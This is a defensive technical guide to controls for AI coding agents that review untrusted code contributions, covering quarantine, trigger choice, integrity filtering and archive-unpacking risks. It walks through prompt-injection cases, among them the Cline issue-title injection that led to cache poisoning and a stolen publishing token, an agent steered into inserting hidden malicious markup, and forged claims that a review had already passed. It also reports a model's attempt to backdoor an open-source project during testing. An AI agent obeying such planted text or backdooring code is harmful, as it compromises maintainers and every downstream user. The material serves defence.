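# Controls for AI agents that handle untrusted code contributions: quarantine, static inspection, human approval and diff-only merging

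## How a stranger's code can harm a project through its AI agent

Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from people their maintainers have never met. Many projects now use AI agents to sort bug reports, review proposed code and write fixes. This saves the maintainers time, but it also exposes a program with some authority over the project to text and files that anyone on the internet can send. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a September 2026 search of the hosting service GitHub found roughly 30,300 automation files that call Anthropic's coding agent, 2,200 that call OpenAI's and 1,600 that call Google's.

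The defence is an intake pipeline, the sequence of steps a contribution goes through from its arrival to its merge or rejection. "Contribution" here means anything an outsider submits, including proposed changes, bug reports, comments, archives and compiled files. In a strict pipeline, the agent never runs or automatically unpacks what an outsider sends, and only text changes that a person has reviewed reach the main codebase.

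### Repositories, runners and agents

A repository holds a project's code and a record of every past change, each of which is called a commit. Reviewers read a diff, which lists line by line what a change adds and removes. Outsiders cannot write to the project's repository, so they edit a fork, which is a copy under their own account. They then open a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge the change into the main codebase. An issue is a bug report or a request, and on most public projects any account can open one.

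Projects also automate their routine work, a practice programmers call continuous integration, or CI. A workflow file in the repository lists jobs and the events that start them, such as a new issue or a new pull request. The jobs run on a machine called a CI runner, usually a virtual one that GitHub discards afterwards. Microsoft's threat intelligence team explained in a 2026 study of these systems that a runner may receive cloud credentials, package-publishing keys and GitHub's own access token along with the code. An access token works as a password for software, and anyone who holds it can do whatever it permits, from posting a comment to publishing a release.

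An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as those for reading files, running commands or posting comments. The harness is the software around the model that loads files, runs the model's tool calls and enforces its permissions. The distinction matters for security because a model that refuses a bad request may accept a reworded version, but no wording can get a command run if the harness has no tool for running commands.

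Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that it works because the owner's instructions and the stranger's text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably rank them by origin. Willison coined the term and distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to say something embarrassing. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as irrelevant to them.

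### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that programmers use in their editors or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow to sort incoming issues and give a first response. Whenever somebody opened an issue, the workflow started Anthropic's Claude on a runner. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, reports that the configuration let any GitHub user trigger the agent and let the agent run shell commands. Rizwan calls this combination "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

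The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) spotted the flaw within days. His *Clinejection* describes a chain that begins with an issue's title, which the workflow pasted straight into the agent's prompt. An attacker could disguise the title as an error message and use it to ask the agent to install a helper package of the attacker's choosing. Such packages may carry a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code would run before the model could inspect it.

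The triage job itself held little worth stealing. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but could not push changes, and the only secret it could directly access was a key for Anthropic's service. But an attacker could use the job to reach Cline's nightly release job through the cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded components between jobs to save time. All workflows on a project's main branch share this cache, and the release job loaded components from it. A job cannot overwrite a cache entry, but GitHub discards the least recently used entries once the total passes 10 GB, and since November 2025 it has done so immediately rather than every 24 hours. An attacker with code running in the triage job could therefore flood the cache to force out the old entries, replace them with altered components, and wait for the release job, which held the publishing tokens, to load them.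 Those nightly tokens could also publish production releases.

Khan reported all this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without getting a substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February. Within half an hour Cline had removed the workflow and begun replacing its tokens, but the team deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. They checked the management page, which showed no active tokens, and assumed they had finished. On 10 February someone anonymously told Khan they had working Cline credentials. He told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

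At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line package. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate autonomous agent, on the user's machine. The version stayed up for about eight hours. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads and that a researcher at Endor Labs judged the overall impact to be low. The low impact depended on the intruder's choice of script, since the intruder could have used the same token to publish a harmful one.

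It is uncertain how much of the chain anyone actually used. Rizwan confirms the configuration, the path through the cache, the botched revocation and the use of the exposed token. He describes the triage flaw as something an attacker could exploit, but doesn't say who took the token or on what day. Khan reproduced only the first step, using a mirror of the repository and his own API key, and the agent complied in every attempt. For the other steps, he relied on GitHub's documented behaviour and on other projects where the cache technique had worked for him. He also found failed nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February with the characteristic trace of his own published tool, which suggests that someone had tampered with the cache by then. Khan said it was unclear whether that person had got in through the triage agent, though he thought it the most obvious path.

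Later accounts differ in how certain they present the exploitation to be. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the workflow, while Willison (2026), in a short note on the case, treats the exploitation as settled. The flaw and the misuse of the token are certain, and a link between them is likely, but nobody has published proof of it.

Cline's audit found no unauthorized commit in its repository. Since no harmful code had been merged, even careful code review would have made no difference.

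### What the attacker can and cannot do

A project should plan for an attacker with no special access to it. Isbarov and colleagues assume someone who cannot push to the main branch, read the project's secrets or use an administrator's account, and who can only submit material through public forms. An intake pipeline must also assume that this person may send archives and compiled files. A stolen maintainer account or a break-in at GitHub calls for other defences.

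Such an attacker can still make attempts for free and, on a public project, read the workflow files to learn which agent runs, what triggers it and which tools it has. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that the site hides from human readers but an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks. Nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so some attackers evidently do look up these details. Of the 43, 17 addressed an issue-triage agent and 19 tried to steal secrets.

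That comes to one attack in 3.3 million items, but this average is a poor guide to the risk of any particular project, because 19 of the 43 attacks went to repositories of just six organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The figure is also a minimum, because the census counted only hidden text in the items themselves. It would miss an instruction in a visible issue title, which is the opening Khan demonstrated at Cline, or one inside the files of a pull request.

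### Three routes to harm

Submitted code can run when a test job executes the code in a pull request, but many files also run without anyone intending it. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security foundation, lists package-installation scripts, build files and workflow definitions among the files that execute automatically. Loading some opaque files (those a reviewer cannot read as source text, such as archives, executables or serialized models) can also run code. Once the code runs, it can harm anything that the machine running it can reach.

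A stranger can steer the agent through text in a title, a comment or the code under review. The text can also be in an agent instruction file, a repository file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that a harness loads as guidance from the project's owner. If the harness loads that file from a stranger's branch, the stranger's instructions carry the owner's authority. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, this worked on several models that ignored the same request in a pull request's description. An attack can succeed without running any outside code. Microsoft describes one that used an issue disguised as a feature request on a copy of a large documentation project, where the agent could search files, read them and open pull requests. The agent followed the issue step by step, added an invisible piece of malicious markup to a page, and proposed the result as a change. Other attacks target the agent's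 own decision. Eight of the 43 that Nakibly and Babo found tried to forge it, for instance by announcing that the issue had already passed review.

A maintainer, or an agent with merge rights, can also merge harmful code. The harm then reaches every user with the next release, even though no code ran during intake and nobody tricked an agent. The contributor may be patient and need not be human. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model spent 34 hours on the attempt. Agents also make review harder because they often change files beyond what somebody asked for. According to OWASP, the most common review failure in agentic coding is that reviewers focus on the requested change and miss the rest.

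Attackers can combine these routes. The chain Khan described at Cline starts with text, leads to running code, and then reaches the release credentials without going through a merge. The documentation attack goes from text to a proposed merge and needs no running code, at least until a visitor opens the page. A control on one route stops only the attacks that have to use that route.

### Willison's three conditions

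According to Willison, an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Instructions injected into the untrusted content can then make the agent send the private data to an attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

A review agent on a CI runner tends to meet all three conditions without anyone deciding that it should. The runner holds tokens and keys, and the pull request is untrusted content. The agent can also send data out, because its job is to post comments. On a public project everyone can read those comments, so blocking the agent's access to the wider internet does not stop it from leaking data. Levi's *GitLost*, a disclosure by the security company Noma, reports the same combination in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows, where an attacker could use a crafted issue in an organisation's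 public repository to extract data from its private ones.

Willison is scornful of filters that promise to catch 95 per cent of injection attacks. He considers that a failing grade in web security, since an attacker can keep rewording the text until something gets through. A project can't withhold untrusted content from the agent either, because the agent's job is to read it. It can, however, remove the agent's access to private data and its means of sending data out by splitting the work into two jobs. One job reads the contribution and holds no secrets. The other checks the result and posts it, and never receives the stranger's text as instructions.

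The test can miss a risk that spans more than one job, as the Cline case shows. Cline's triage job could write to a cache that a more powerful job trusted, yet it looked fairly safe on its own because, as Willison observes in his note on the case, it had no access to the publishing secrets. Microsoft recommends a broader version of the test, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which no workflow should at once process untrusted input, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and be able to change state or communicate externally. Writing to a cache counts as changing state, but even this rule can mislead a team that applies it to one job at a time, since the agent and the secrets may be in different jobs that share a store.

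### Which control closes which route

The pipeline guards against submitted code running through quarantine and static inspection. Quarantine is storage where a submitted file can be held and examined but not executed, and which the agent's workspace cannot reach. Static inspection means examining code or files without executing any part of them. The pipeline also limits what the agent can see and do, so that an attacker whose text succeeds in steering the agent gains little. Merge approval and the diff-only merge path guard against harmful merges. Merge approval is a maintainer's permission for a specific change to enter the main codebase. The diff-only merge path accepts only a readable text change, which a separate job applies to a clean copy.

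Run approval, a maintainer's permission for an automatic job to start on an outside contribution, applies both to code that the job would run and to text that could steer the agent. It protects less than it seems to. Isbarov and colleagues point out that withholding approval blocks the attacks they studied, but granting it restores full exposure. Approving a run after a glance at the contribution's harmless-looking title does not make the run any safer.

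Cline's repairs mostly addressed the first two routes and the release process. Rizwan reports that the team removed the AI triage workflows, stopped using the cache in every job that handles publishing credentials, and replaced long-lived npm tokens with publishing tied to a particular workflow run. Any future automation is to be read-only, with no shell access. Khan had proposed the milder step of keeping the agent but limiting it to reading files and making the few GitHub calls that triage requires. This would have preserved most of the convenience and stopped the attack at its first step.

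The order of the steps depends on what each one may access. Files go into quarantine before any tool opens them, and the agent reads only what the earlier steps have let through. The maintainer decides last, just before the merge, so that the decision applies to the exact change being merged.

| Step | What happens | Route it closes or narrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Admission | The project decides what may enter and who may start the agent; a maintainer gives or withholds run approval | Running code, steering text |
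| 2. Quarantine | Opaque files go to storage outside the agent's reach, where nothing can execute them | Running code |
| 3. Opening | An isolated tool lists and extracts the contents without running them | Running code |
| 4. Static inspection | Scanners and people examine the code and files without executing them | Running code, harmful merge |
| 5. Agent review | The agent reads the contribution without secrets, a shell or the outsider's instruction files | Steering text |
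| 6. Merge approval | A maintainer reads one specific change and accepts or rejects it | Harmful merge |
| 7. Diff-only merge | A separate job applies the approved text change to a clean copy | Harmful merge |

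## Deciding what may enter, who may start the agent and what it may see

A project should decide what it will accept from strangers before it installs an agent or a scanner, because the tools' defaults become the policy if nobody has written one. There is also little time to decide once an agent is running. Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZitPit* that when a developer asks an agent to set up a repository, it may clone the code, load the instruction files, install the dependencies and run the build hooks before a person has reviewed any of it.

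The policy can fit on one page. It lists the file types the project accepts, the events and accounts that may start an automatic job, and the text the agent may read. Most projects will need a few exceptions, so it should also name the people who can grant them.

### Defaults by file type

In the table below, "accept" means the file goes on to the next step as text, not that anyone will merge it. "Hold" means the agent and the automatic jobs leave the file alone until a maintainer or an isolated tool has examined it. "Refuse" means the project rejects the file and asks for something it can read. These defaults suit a public project that ships source code.

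| File type | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Accept | A reviewer can read every line. It may still contain harmful logic or text aimed at the agent, so no job with secrets should run it. |
| Documentation | Accept | People can read it, but hidden comments and markup also reach the agent. |
| Dependency lists and lock files | Hold | One changed line can bring in a package whose installation script runs automatically. |
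| Build scripts and workflow files | Hold | CI runners execute them as a matter of routine. |
| Agent instruction files | Hold | A harness may load them with the owner's authority. Until a maintainer decides, the agent should use the main branch's copy. |
| Archives | Hold | Nobody can review the contents until an isolated tool has opened the archive. |
| Executables | Refuse | A reviewer cannot read them, and the project can usually build its own from source. |
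| Serialized models | Hold | Loading some formats runs code stored in the file. A project that ships no models can refuse them. |

The pipeline has to sort files by what they do and contain, because the contributor chooses their names. CLAUDE.md is formatted like documentation but belongs with the instruction files, and an archive renamed as a text file still belongs with the archives. If a pull request mixes source text with a held file, the safest course is to hold the whole request and ask the contributor to split it, since the source text may depend on the held file.

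Dependency lists deserve suspicion because a single new line can bring in code that a reviewer can't see by checking that line. Taylor and colleagues note that a JavaScript dependency fetched from a Git repository can trigger scripts, that a Python source package can pull in further build requirements, and that Rust packages can run code during compilation.

GitHub sets a similar limit in Agentic Workflows, its system for running coding agents on CI runners. GitHub's *Glossary* lists dependency lists, lock files and workflow files among the protected files. An agent's attempt to change one fails by default, but a project can have the system open an issue for a person to inspect instead. This restricts only the agent's own changes, so the project still needs a rule for new workflow files submitted by outsiders.

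Some projects need to change the defaults. The maintainers of an image decoder, for example, need the malformed image that makes it crash, because a bug report may be useless without it. They can quarantine sample files and still refuse executables.

### Permissions in steps

If a maintainer can only accept or reject an archive, they must either turn away one that may hold a useful test case or let it onto a working machine. ZitPit, an open-source system by Taylor and colleagues, has seven possible verdicts instead of two. They designed it for software that a developer or an agent fetches from outside, but the same steps suit material that strangers send in.

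| Verdict | What it permits | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| FETCH_ONLY | Downloading the item, but not running it on a protected machine | A dependency or repository that is new to the system |
| UNPACK_ONLY | Expanding an archive, but not running anything in it | Static inspection |
| BUILD_NO_NETWORK | Building in a controlled environment without general network access | Analysis of an installer or build script |
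| TEST_NO_SECRETS | Testing in an isolated environment without sensitive material | Checks on an apparently harmless item |
| RUN_DEV | Running on a protected developer machine while the approval is fresh | An approved development dependency |
| RUN_CI | Running on a CI machine, under stricter identity requirements | An approved CI dependency |
| BLOCKED | Nothing | A malicious, unsupported or out-of-date item |

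An outsider's contribution would start at FETCH_ONLY. An archive could move to UNPACK_ONLY inside quarantine, and a source change could reach TEST_NO_SECRETS on a machine without credentials. Neither needs the two RUN verdicts before a maintainer has merged it. The verdicts below RUN don't permit the agent to run anything. An isolated tool unpacks the archive, and the agent reads the resulting text.

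ZitPit also keeps a record of each decision. The record holds the name someone requested, the exact version that name pointed to, the result of the origin check, the verdict, a link to the evidence, the context, and whether the permission has expired or been revoked. The exact version matters most because a branch or version label can later point to different code, whereas a commit's identifier depends on its contents. If a contributor adds a commit after a maintainer has granted permission, the identifier no longer matches and the permission does not carry over. After an attack, a team can use the record to find every machine on which it had allowed the item.

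People bypass controls that slow them down, so Taylor and colleagues measured the delay. They requested each of five public repositories (git, go, node, cpython and terraform) five times in each of three modes. The median direct request over the internet took 433 to 1,062 milliseconds, depending on the repository. Requests for approved copies took 32 to 44 milliseconds from disk and 13 to 16 from memory.

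These figures prove very little. Each request was a reference lookup, which returns the names of branches and tags and the commits they point to, but downloads no files. The test therefore found, unsurprisingly, that a short list comes back faster from a nearby cache than from a distant server. It also covered only items that somebody had already approved, whereas every outside contribution is new. Unpacking, scanning and waiting for a maintainer cause the delays that matter in an intake pipeline, and the test measured none of them. Taylor and colleagues call the result "deliberately modest" and say that it does not extend to full downloads or package managers.

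ZitPit is also unfinished. Taylor and colleagues list the Git lookup path, the blocking of certain commands in protected sessions and a filter on outgoing data as implemented. Control over npm and Python packages, and over the instruction files and hooks that take effect when someone opens a repository, is still planned. Files that arrive by another path, such as a browser download or an archive already inside the repository, can escape the checks. The verdicts and the record are worth copying today, but installing ZitPit may not enforce the file table above.

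### Which event starts the job

On GitHub, much of the policy on running code is a choice between two triggers, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`. Both start a workflow when someone opens or updates a pull request, but they differ in whose files the runner uses and which secrets it has, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains.

With `pull_request`, GitHub makes a trial merge of the outsider's change and takes both the code and the workflow file from the result. The outsider can therefore rewrite the job's instructions as well as the code it tests. If the change comes from a fork, GitHub limits what the job could steal by making its access token read-only and withholding other secrets. This comes close to ZitPit's TEST_NO_SECRETS, although an ordinary runner still has internet access.

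With `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch. A checkout step, which copies code onto the runner, also fetches that branch unless the workflow names another version. Because none of the outsider's code runs by default, GitHub gives the workflow the project's secrets and a token that may have write access. Projects use this trigger to label pull requests or post the results of checks.

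The danger comes from combining the second trigger's privileges with the first trigger's code. Suppose a developer wants to test a fork's change against a private package registry, which requires a secret. They pick `pull_request_target` and set the checkout step to fetch the outsider's version. Nothing harmful has run yet, but the next step might be `make test`, which executes commands from a file the outsider wrote, on a machine that holds the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". Installing the fork's dependencies would be just as dangerous.

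An AI agent usually needs a secret key to call its model, but GitHub withholds secrets from a fork's `pull_request` job. A team that wants automatic reviews of outside work is therefore more likely to use the risky `pull_request_target` trigger, or another that runs with secrets, such as new comments. The job may then meet all three of Willison's conditions, even if the workflow never executes the fork's code.

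Attackers look for this mistake on a large scale. *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃* (三木, 2026), a Japanese trade press report, describes a campaign that began on 11 March 2026 and sent more than 500 malicious pull requests from six accounts, with one account sending over 475 of them in 26 hours. The security company Wiz put the success rate below 10 per cent, and most of the targeted projects had taken precautions. But 三木 observes that a rate just under 10 per cent could still mean nearly 50 successful thefts. The trigger also starts without approval, so a maintainer who relied on run approval would have had no chance to refuse.

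GitHub has tightened the defaults several times. Since December 2025, it has always taken the workflow file from the default branch (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). Before that, an outsider could open a pull request against an old branch and trigger a vulnerable workflow that the maintainers had already fixed on the default branch.

GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its standard checkout component on 18 June. This version refuses to fetch a fork's pull request in a `pull_request_target` job. It does the same in a `workflow_run` job, which starts after another workflow, if a pull request triggered that earlier workflow. GitHub planned to extend the refusal to older supported versions on 16 July, and TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* confirms that updated versions now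 have it. Projects that pinned the component to an exact version, which is otherwise good security practice, do not get the change until they upgrade.

The refusal is easy to get around, even by accident. A workflow can still fetch the fork's code with an ordinary Git command, or start from a comment instead of a pull request. A developer can also turn the protection off with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

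A broader change is due on 2 December 2026, when public repositories will start blocking the `pull_request_target` trigger unless a policy explicitly allows it, according to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). Private repositories will keep the old behaviour. GitHub first set the date for 2 November, and it scheduled two-hour trials on 9 and 16 November so that projects could find out what would break. A project that needs the trigger can allow it only for particular workflow files, which is better than allowing it everywhere.

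None of this applies to an agent that starts when someone opens an issue, as Cline's did. A project can test outside code with `pull_request` and accept that the job has no secrets. When the job runs an agent, the project should treat every trigger that supplies secrets as equally dangerous, and give the job the contribution as text to read, not as its working directory.

### Who may start the agent

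The simplest author filter checks the account that triggered an event and cancels the job if that account lacks a required role. In Agentic Workflows, ordinary code runs this check before the agent starts, so text in an issue cannot bypass it. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, the default setting admits administrators, maintainers and anyone with write access. A project can let anyone start the agent, but GitHub rates that setting as high risk in a public repository.

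Workflows that start from `pull_request` also ignore forks by default. The system compares the numeric identifiers of the two repositories, so an attacker cannot get around this by renaming a fork. The owner can admit forks from a named organisation or from anyone.

In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a public preview of rules that apply to all automatic jobs, with or without an agent. An actor rule limits which users, roles or apps can start workflows, and an event rule limits which events can trigger them. Without an actor rule, anyone with write access to a repository can start its workflows. An administrator can first run the rules in a trial mode that records what they would have blocked.

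These protections depend on the surrounding configuration. Agentic Workflows became generally available in late October 2026, and InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that its safeguards do not cover jobs a project has written itself or workflows it has given direct write permission. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the standard arrangement, in which the agent can only read and separate jobs do the writing. This separation limits the damage if an author filter lets the wrong person through.

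An author filter has a more basic gap, because the person who starts an agent often didn't write what it reads. A maintainer might ask the agent to summarise a discussion with comments from forty strangers. The maintainer has the right role, so the job starts and the agent receives all forty comments.

### What the agent may see

Integrity filtering, also part of Agentic Workflows, closes this gap by removing untrusted items before the agent receives them. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes five levels of trust. "Merged" covers merged pull requests and commits on the default branch. "Approved" covers items from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository. "Unapproved" covers items from contributors, including first-time ones. "None" covers those from anonymous accounts and first-time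 users with no history, and "blocked" covers those from accounts the project has banned.

The system works out an item's level in a fixed order:

1. The author's relationship to the repository sets the starting level.
2. If the author is on the project's list of trusted users or bots, the item rises to approved. GitHub puts some of its own bots on that list, including Copilot and Dependabot.
3. If a maintainer has attached one of the project's approval labels, the item rises to approved.
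4. If a maintainer has added an endorsing reaction, such as a thumbs-up, the item rises to approved. The project has to switch this feature on.
5. If a maintainer has added a disapproving reaction, the item falls to a set ceiling, normally "none", whatever the previous three steps did.
6. If the author is on the block list, the system removes the item, and nothing can restore it.

Each workflow has a minimum level, and the agent receives only items that reach it. For public repositories, the default minimum is "approved". The system removes everything below the minimum without telling the agent, but logs each removal so that a maintainer can check it. A project can also limit which repositories the agent may read.

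Underneath the levels is an older security model called decentralized information flow control. Every item and every agent carries two sets of tags: a secrecy set, $S$, which records where data came from, and an integrity set, $I$, which records how far to trust it. An agent may read an item only if

$$S_{\text{item}} \subseteq S_{\text{agent}} \quad \text{and} \quad I_{\text{item}} \supseteq I_{\text{agent}}.$$

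To read an item, the agent must have clearance for every source the item came from, and the item must have every mark of trust the agent requires. The rules are reversed for writing, so the destination must be cleared for every source the agent has read, and the agent must have every mark of trust the destination requires. An agent that has read a private repository could therefore write only to places cleared for that repository's data. A GitHub-specific component assigns the tags for clearance and trust, and a second component compares the sets of tags without interpreting them. GitHub Next separated the two so that it could add other data sources later without changing the comparison.

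GitHub so far enforces only integrity. It tracks secrecy tags but does not act on them, and GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another. Noma's GitLost disclosure described this kind of leak. The default minimum integrity level should hide a stranger's crafted issue from the agent, but a project that lowers it loses that protection and has no secrecy check to stop a leak.

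The filter works on what the agent fetches through GitHub's tool server or command-line program. If a workflow pastes an issue's title straight into the prompt, as Cline's did, the title would bypass the filter. An issue's author may also be able to edit the issue after a maintainer has endorsed it with an approval label. GitHub Next does not mention any step that withdraws the endorsement when the text changes. Until it is clear whether one exists, a maintainer should treat a label as approval of the issue's future text too, and so has good reason to use labels sparingly.

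### A newcomer's honest fix

Suppose a first-time contributor opens a pull request from a fork to fix an error in two lines of source code. The file policy accepts the change, and the tests can run under `pull_request` without secrets. But the agent does not start, because the author lacks the required role and the change comes from a fork. If a maintainer starts the agent by hand, the default minimum hides the pull request from it, so the agent cannot review the change.

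The maintainer can attach an approval label, but doing so responsibly requires reading the pull request first. After reading a two-line fix, the maintainer has little need for an agent's opinion of it. The label also raises the level of that pull request only. After the fix is merged, its author counts as a contributor, and their next pull request starts at "unapproved", which is still below the default. Even someone with fifty merged fixes stays at that level until the project makes them a collaborator or lists them as a trusted user.

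Filtering can also mislead the agent about work it is allowed to see. If the filter hides a newcomer's comment that a maintainer's patch fails on Windows, the agent reviews the patch without that warning.

GitHub's advice does not settle where to set the minimum. GitHub Next recommends "merged" for agents that review code, but an agent with that setting cannot handle intake because it sees no unreviewed outside contributions. For agents that sort issues, GitHub Next suggests "unapproved", while GitHub's glossary recommends "none". "None" fits an intake agent better, because "unapproved" shuts out many ordinary users who report bugs, yet an attacker could pass it after one small accepted correction. A project that wants the agent to read strangers' work should let it read all of it, and protect itself by giving the agent no secrets and no power to act.

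### A stolen account

The filters also fail when an attacker uses a contributor's stolen account. On 10 November 2026 an attacker used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to probe 61,764 repositories for write access. AndreyEx's *Хакеры взломали 4800 аккаунтов GitHub, чтобы украсть учетные данные*, a Russian-language summary of research by the security company Aikido, says the attacker opened pull requests disguised as notes on dependencies. Where an account had enough rights, the attacker altered a workflow, added a new one on a short-lived branch, or planted a script that ran when npm installed the package. The attacker then stole the runner's credentials, including keys for AI services, reversed the changes and deleted the logs, all in under a minute. Aikido confirmed thefts from at least 1,835 sources.

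The attack did not need an AI agent, but an author filter would not have protected one from it. A stolen account with write access has the role required to start the agent. Fork checks do not apply to a branch in the project's own repository. Integrity filtering rates the intruder's comments as approved, a limit that GitHub Next acknowledges. An intruder with a maintainer's account can also label a stranger's issue to pass it to the agent. The block list overrides all of this, but only once somebody has noticed the intrusion. Aikido found that 92 per cent of the disguised pull requests were still open.

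Rules work better when they ignore the author's standing. A project can require a second person to review workflow files and installation scripts, whoever submits them. This review has to happen before a job starts, because a workflow on a short-lived branch can do damage without being merged. An actor rule, which limits who may start workflows, helps here. If most contributors can write code but not start workflows, an attacker who takes over one of their accounts can't start them either. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account may be able to change the rules, unless the organisation sets them above the repository level.

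## Holding archives and binaries in quarantine

Quarantine applies regardless of the sender's standing. An archive from a maintainer's account goes through the same steps as one from a newcomer, since the account may be stolen and a reviewer can't read the file in either case. The file-type policy determines which files to hold. Once a file is held, no program should interpret its contents until a maintainer chooses to have it opened. If the policy refuses an executable, it needs to be recorded but not stored, unless a maintainer grants an exception.

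### From arrival to storage

A small intake job can do all of this without a language model. It needs permission only to read the contribution and write to the store.

1. Receive the bytes without opening them. The job copies the file as a plain stream and stops if it exceeds the upload limit. It makes no preview or thumbnail, because either would hand the contents to a parser.
2. Compute a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns the file into a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes.
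3. Record who sent the file, when it arrived, and which pull request, issue or comment it came with.
4. Store the file under a generated name, such as a random identifier with no extension, and without execute permission.
5. Keep the store outside the agent's workspace, behind credentials that the agent's runner does not have.
6. Give the agent a metadata record in place of the file.

The randomly generated name avoids the problems that a name chosen by the contributor can cause. Python's documentation on archives advises programmers to check filenames for control characters, lookalike letters, foreign path separators and extensions that make a file run when somebody clicks on it.

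Removing execute permission stops the operating system from starting a quarantined file directly, but anyone can still pass a script to an interpreter, which only needs to read it. Keeping the quarantine store separate gives stronger protection. GitHub's shared cache is unsuitable for this store, as the Cline case showed. Artifact storage, where a workflow run saves files for later jobs to download, is also unsuitable.

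### The metadata record

| Field | Content | Shown to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The generated name | Yes |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the bytes received | Yes |
| Size | Bytes counted on arrival | Yes |
| Type | An entry from a fixed list, chosen by signatures in the file, not by its extension | Yes |
| Source | Number of the pull request, issue or comment | Yes |
| Time received | Date and time in UTC | Yes |
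| Reason for the hold | The policy rule that applied | Yes |
| Status | Held, released, replaced or deleted | Yes |
| Sender | Account name and numeric identifier | Number only |
| Original name | The name the contributor gave the file | No |
| Extraction | Tool, version, limits, and a list of extracted files with their hashes | No |
| Decision | Who decided, when, for what purpose, on what evidence, and until when | No |

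The agent does not see a quarantined file's original name, because a filename is free text and a stranger can write an instruction in it. It sees only numbers, hashes, times and entries from a fixed list, which are enough for it to tell the contributor that the maintainers are holding a 2 MB archive for examination.

A maintainer can use the hash to release one exact file and to recognise the same file if somebody sends it again. The hash is a weak way to detect malicious files, though, because an attacker can change one byte and get a new hash.

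### What can go wrong during unpacking

Unpacking an archive can do harm even though it does not run the files inside. In *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits*, Larson (2025) describes an archive as closer to a series of instructions to a file system than to a neat bundle of files. Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, lists ten weaknesses in how the Python language and its installers handled archives, most of them from 2024 and 2025.

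Each entry in an archive has its own destination path. If the path starts at the top of the disk or contains "..", which means the parent folder, an extractor that doesn't check paths will write outside the target folder and may overwrite a program or a configuration file. The extractor should work out the full destination of every entry and refuse any that falls outside a new, empty folder. safezip, a protective wrapper around Python's ZIP module, also blocks the Windows forms of such paths. It normalises the characters in each name first, so that an attacker cannot disguise the dots.

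Links can defeat a simple path check. A symbolic link points to another path, and a hard link gives an existing file a second name. An archive can create a link to an outside folder and then write through it with a later entry whose path looks ordinary. It can also link to a private file, which a later step might copy into a public report. Python's "data" filter for the tar format refuses links that lead outside the target folder, but Larson lists four ways around Python's tar filters, including a critical flaw that let an archive write anywhere. It is safer to refuse all links, since few bug reports need them. This is the default in safetar, a similar wrapper for tar files.

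The data filter also rejects device files, which give access to hardware or system services, and it has been Python's default since version 3.14. It does not cover ZIP files, and *Implement PEP 706*, the change that brought the filter to Python 3.9, notes that Python's general unpacking function does not accept a filter for them. A pipeline that opens both tar and ZIP files needs separate checks for each. It should also clear all permission bits that let a file run. Python's rules for source packages require tools to clear the bits that give a program its owner's privileges, but recommend keeping the ordinary execute bit, which an installer may need but a quarantine does not.

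Zip and tar archives can both contain two entries with the same name. In a tar file, the later entry is supposed to overwrite the earlier one. A scanner might therefore check a harmless copy while the extractor keeps a malicious one. On a file system that ignores case, "Readme" and "README" also collide. The extractor should normalise the names, convert them to lower case, and refuse the archive if any two match.

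Two programs can extract different files from the same archive. A ZIP file describes each entry twice, once beside the data and once in a central directory at the end. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54368* (2025) explains that uv, a popular Python installer, read the entries in sequence without comparing them with the directory. An attacker could therefore build one archive that gave legitimate files to some installers and malicious ones to others. The archive's hash would be the same for every installer, so the record should name the extraction tool and its version, and reviewers should work from that tool's output.

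Quarantine can include a check that rejects ambiguous archives, which different tools may unpack differently. *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) describes how the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python packages, rejects ZIP files with duplicate names, mismatched entries, data after the end, or more than one end marker. PyPI first tested the 15,000 most downloaded projects. Of the 13,468 that publish packages in the ZIP-based format, 13,460 had no problem with either the ZIP format or the package's own file list, so strict rules disrupt very few of a registry's projects. A project that takes bug reports may see more odd archives, because reporters don't all use standard packaging tools and may submit a malformed archive as the test case.

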